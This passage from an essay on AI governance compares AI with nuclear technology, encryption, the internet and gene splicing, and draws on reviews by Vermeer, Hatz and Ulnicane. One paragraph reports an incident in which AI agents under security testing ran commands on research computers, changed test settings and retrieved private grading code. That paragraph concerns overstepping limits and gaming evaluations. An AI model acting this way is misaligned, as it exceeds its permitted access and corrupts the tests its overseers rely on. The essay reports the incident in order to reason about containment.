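No one can rely on the public being indifferent to AI, because people knowingly use it every day and most American voters in one 2026 poll found it threatening or at least concerning. *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* (John, 2026) argues that people deliberate better about mundane technologies than about novel ones, where facts and values are harder to separate. If that is right, a citizens' panel could discuss chatbots in schools, which are now familiar, more usefully than the 2008 panels could discuss brain chips. Organisers would still have to decide what the panel was for. *What we know about effective public engagement on CRISPR and beyond* (Scheufele, Krause and colleagues,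 2021) found that groups calling for engagement on gene editing often had a limited understanding of what it was meant to achieve.

### Nuclear technology and encryption

Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, compared AI with four technologies. He chose them because influential people already wanted to govern AI in similar ways, and because they differ from one another enough to offer different lessons. His main comparisons were these:

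| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Military and civilian uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the 1970s, and Vermeer deliberately excluded biological weapons. If they were included, the "no" for military uses would be wrong, because the Soviet Union had already begun its secret weapons programme.

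After the Second World War the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. A 1946 law gave the government ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and of the related technical information. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States also proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international body would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet government rejected the plan because, according to one study in Hatz's review, it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

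Later efforts to control nuclear weapons did better. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Vermeer attributes much of this success to controls on things that inspectors can find and count, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles. The superpowers also had to want the controls. The study of the Baruch Plan argues that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from preventing more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

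Neither cause is fully present in AI. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can restrict their sale, but chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect than uranium. Once a developer has trained a model, someone can also copy its weights. This has no nuclear equivalent, because a country that steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium. The United States and China also have not agreed on which kinds of AI would endanger them both.

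Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can read them, is a precedent for government attempts to control information itself. Until the 1970s it was mostly a government matter. Then academics with public grants invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared losing its ability to read foreign messages, so it tried to stop the grants and warned the organisers of a scientific conference that they might break the law on arms exports. After hearings in Congress, the agency began talking to universities, and by about 1980 the two sides had agreed on a limited security review of research papers.

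The agreement did not last. For two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, while banks, hospitals and online shops came to need it. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and free-speech court cases also weakened the controls, and officials lifted most of them within a few years. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway and American software companies lost customers abroad. Engineers had also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. In 2023 researchers found security holes linked to this practice in a radio standard used by emergency services.

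Vermeer concludes that the right way to govern AI depends on what it turns out to be like. If it is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, they could borrow from nuclear controls. If it poses little danger, they could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he recommends building shared norms among researchers, as with genetic engineering, and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

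AI may fit more than one of these descriptions. Training the best model is expensive, but matching it a year or two later is much cheaper. Controls on chips could therefore delay the spread of dangerous abilities without stopping it, and governments would need to use the delay to prepare. Norms can also fail. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos, against Chinese rules and international warnings. Other researchers had known about his work but did not stop him.

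### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, began with policy instead of with individual technologies. They analysed 49 policy documents on AI from Europe and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018, and compared them with research on governing emerging technologies. They drew six lessons:

- Give government, business and civil society a balanced part in decisions.
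- Expect the state to reduce risks and settle conflicts of interest, as well as to correct markets.
- Direct technology at social problems as well as at economic growth.
- Cooperate across borders instead of treating AI as a race.
- Use the long tradition of computer ethics, and rely less on medical ethics.
- Adopt responsible innovation, with public involvement throughout a project.

The most specific lesson concerns ethics. Medical ethics largely assumes that the research is worth doing and concentrates on protecting patients, but some AI products may not be worth building. The other lessons are closer to recommendations than findings, because Ulnicane and colleagues took them from academic writing on good governance and did not test whether technologies governed this way had turned out better.

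Vermeer, Hatz, and Ulnicane and colleagues all doubt that any single governance model will suit AI everywhere. They also give private organisations a role in governing it, though for different reasons.

Vermeer thinks the internet's early development may be a best case of public money combined with private leadership. The American government paid for the first networks, then in 1995 handed the main one over to private companies. Engineers continued to set technical standards by publishing drafts for anyone to criticise. Ulnicane and colleagues object to policy documents that present the internet as a success while ignoring surveillance and unequal access. They disagree partly about which outcome to judge. Open standards helped millions of networks work together but did nothing to stop companies from collecting their users' data.

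The accounts contradict each other more sharply on how many people should take part. Maynard and Dudley credit broad engagement for nanotechnology's success. Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 pause on gene splicing partly to a small community discussing a narrow question of laboratory safety. When scientists later debated editing human embryos, more groups took part, the questions were ethical as well as technical, and the participants reached no agreement. Both accounts could be right if the number of people needed depends on the task. A few specialists can quickly agree on how to isolate a dangerous model, but they have no special authority to decide which jobs AI should do.

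The works in Hatz's review also conflict with the call for cooperation. One group proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries threaten to attack the computing facilities needed for superintelligence, to deter one another from seeking dominance through it. Another studies how American experts shared nuclear safety methods with Soviet, Russian and Chinese counterparts, and finds that sharing the more complex methods required a high degree of trust. Countries preparing to sabotage each other's data centres will struggle to build that trust.

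### Six differences that matter

AI is improving much faster than most earlier technologies. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. This pace makes the nuclear precedent less applicable to AI, since 23 years passed between the first bomb and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It also strengthens the case for provisional rules like those for gene splicing, which officials at one stage revised every few months.

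Private companies also lead the research. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that the companies' unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first and are withholding their methods. They decided whom to tell, whereas in the 1970s the NSA tried to keep academics' discoveries quiet. Nuclear weapons and gene splicing are therefore weaker precedents, because the state owned or funded most of that work. The voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials become more relevant, because officials again depend on what companies choose to disclose.

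Software is easy to copy. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. For models with openly released weights, past attempts to control encryption are a much better guide than controls on uranium. Nuclear-style controls remain more promising for models that companies keep on their own guarded computers.

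One AI system can do many unrelated things. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had designed proteins that showed signs of binding their targets in laboratory tests (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). That month Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found that a version of GPT-6.2 could also control a simulated humanoid robot, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The gene-splicing rules are a weaker precedent here, because they listed the experiments that needed the strictest containment, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. The American framework for biotechnology, which divided products among existing agencies by use, looks more useful.

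Regulators who examine each use of a technology separately can miss the combined effect. The former chair of Britain's GM committee told Kearnes and colleagues that the committee could reasonably approve one insect-resistant crop, since farmers would grow it on only part of the land. But if every farmer grew such crops, the harm to insects and birds could be enormous, and he knew of no mechanism for adding up the effects of separate approvals. Regulators could similarly approve a hundred AI tools for hiring, lending and teaching without noticing that most of them relied on the same flawed model.

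AI agents can do things that nobody told them to do. During OpenAI's security tests in July 2026, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). This makes nuclear power a weaker precedent, because its layers of protection guard against equipment failure and human error, and a reactor does not look for ways around them. Gene splicing is closer, because biologists planned for organisms that could escape and multiply, but bacteria cannot work out how their containment works. Banks' controls on their own staff, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment, may be a better guide than either.

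AI increasingly helps to develop AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. This weakens every precedent in which people had time to study a technology before the next version arrived, because no earlier technology did so much of its own research.

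Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite tight security. In a study that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord argues from this that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and little time would remain. If AI speeds up research, there may be even less time than Ord assumed.

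### Is AI too different?

Some people conclude that precedents are useless. A 2016 study for the European Parliament, quoted by Ulnicane and colleagues, predicted a break with the past so sharp that even the internet and mobile phones could not serve as starting points. Critics of the nuclear comparison likewise object that AI has thousands of purposes, unlike a bomb, which has one, and that experts still dispute AI's dangers.

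Ulnicane and colleagues reply that new technologies commonly combine rapid growth, large effects and great uncertainty, and that many worries about AI, such as inequality and abuse of power, are old. Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be useful even if they are not closely alike. She searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and sorted the 43 she selected by the problem they addressed, from early control of the technology to domestic safety rules. She found that they used the history to describe rivalry more precisely, to identify policies that would fail, and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. Differences between the two technologies can also be informative, for example by showing that IAEA inspections would not work for software.

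Her method probably favours this conclusion, since she left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or making recommendations. Using a past failure as a warning also requires the same check of causes as using a past success as a model. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid AI treaties that lock in one country's lead, but only if today's governments would react to them as Stalin's did to the plan.

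People who reject all precedents still have to predict how companies, voters and rival governments will behave, and what they know about this comes from earlier cases. Their objection is much stronger when the question is how AI itself will behave. Nuclear history can help a negotiator guess whether China would accept inspections, but it is little help in predicting what a thousand unsupervised AI agents will do.
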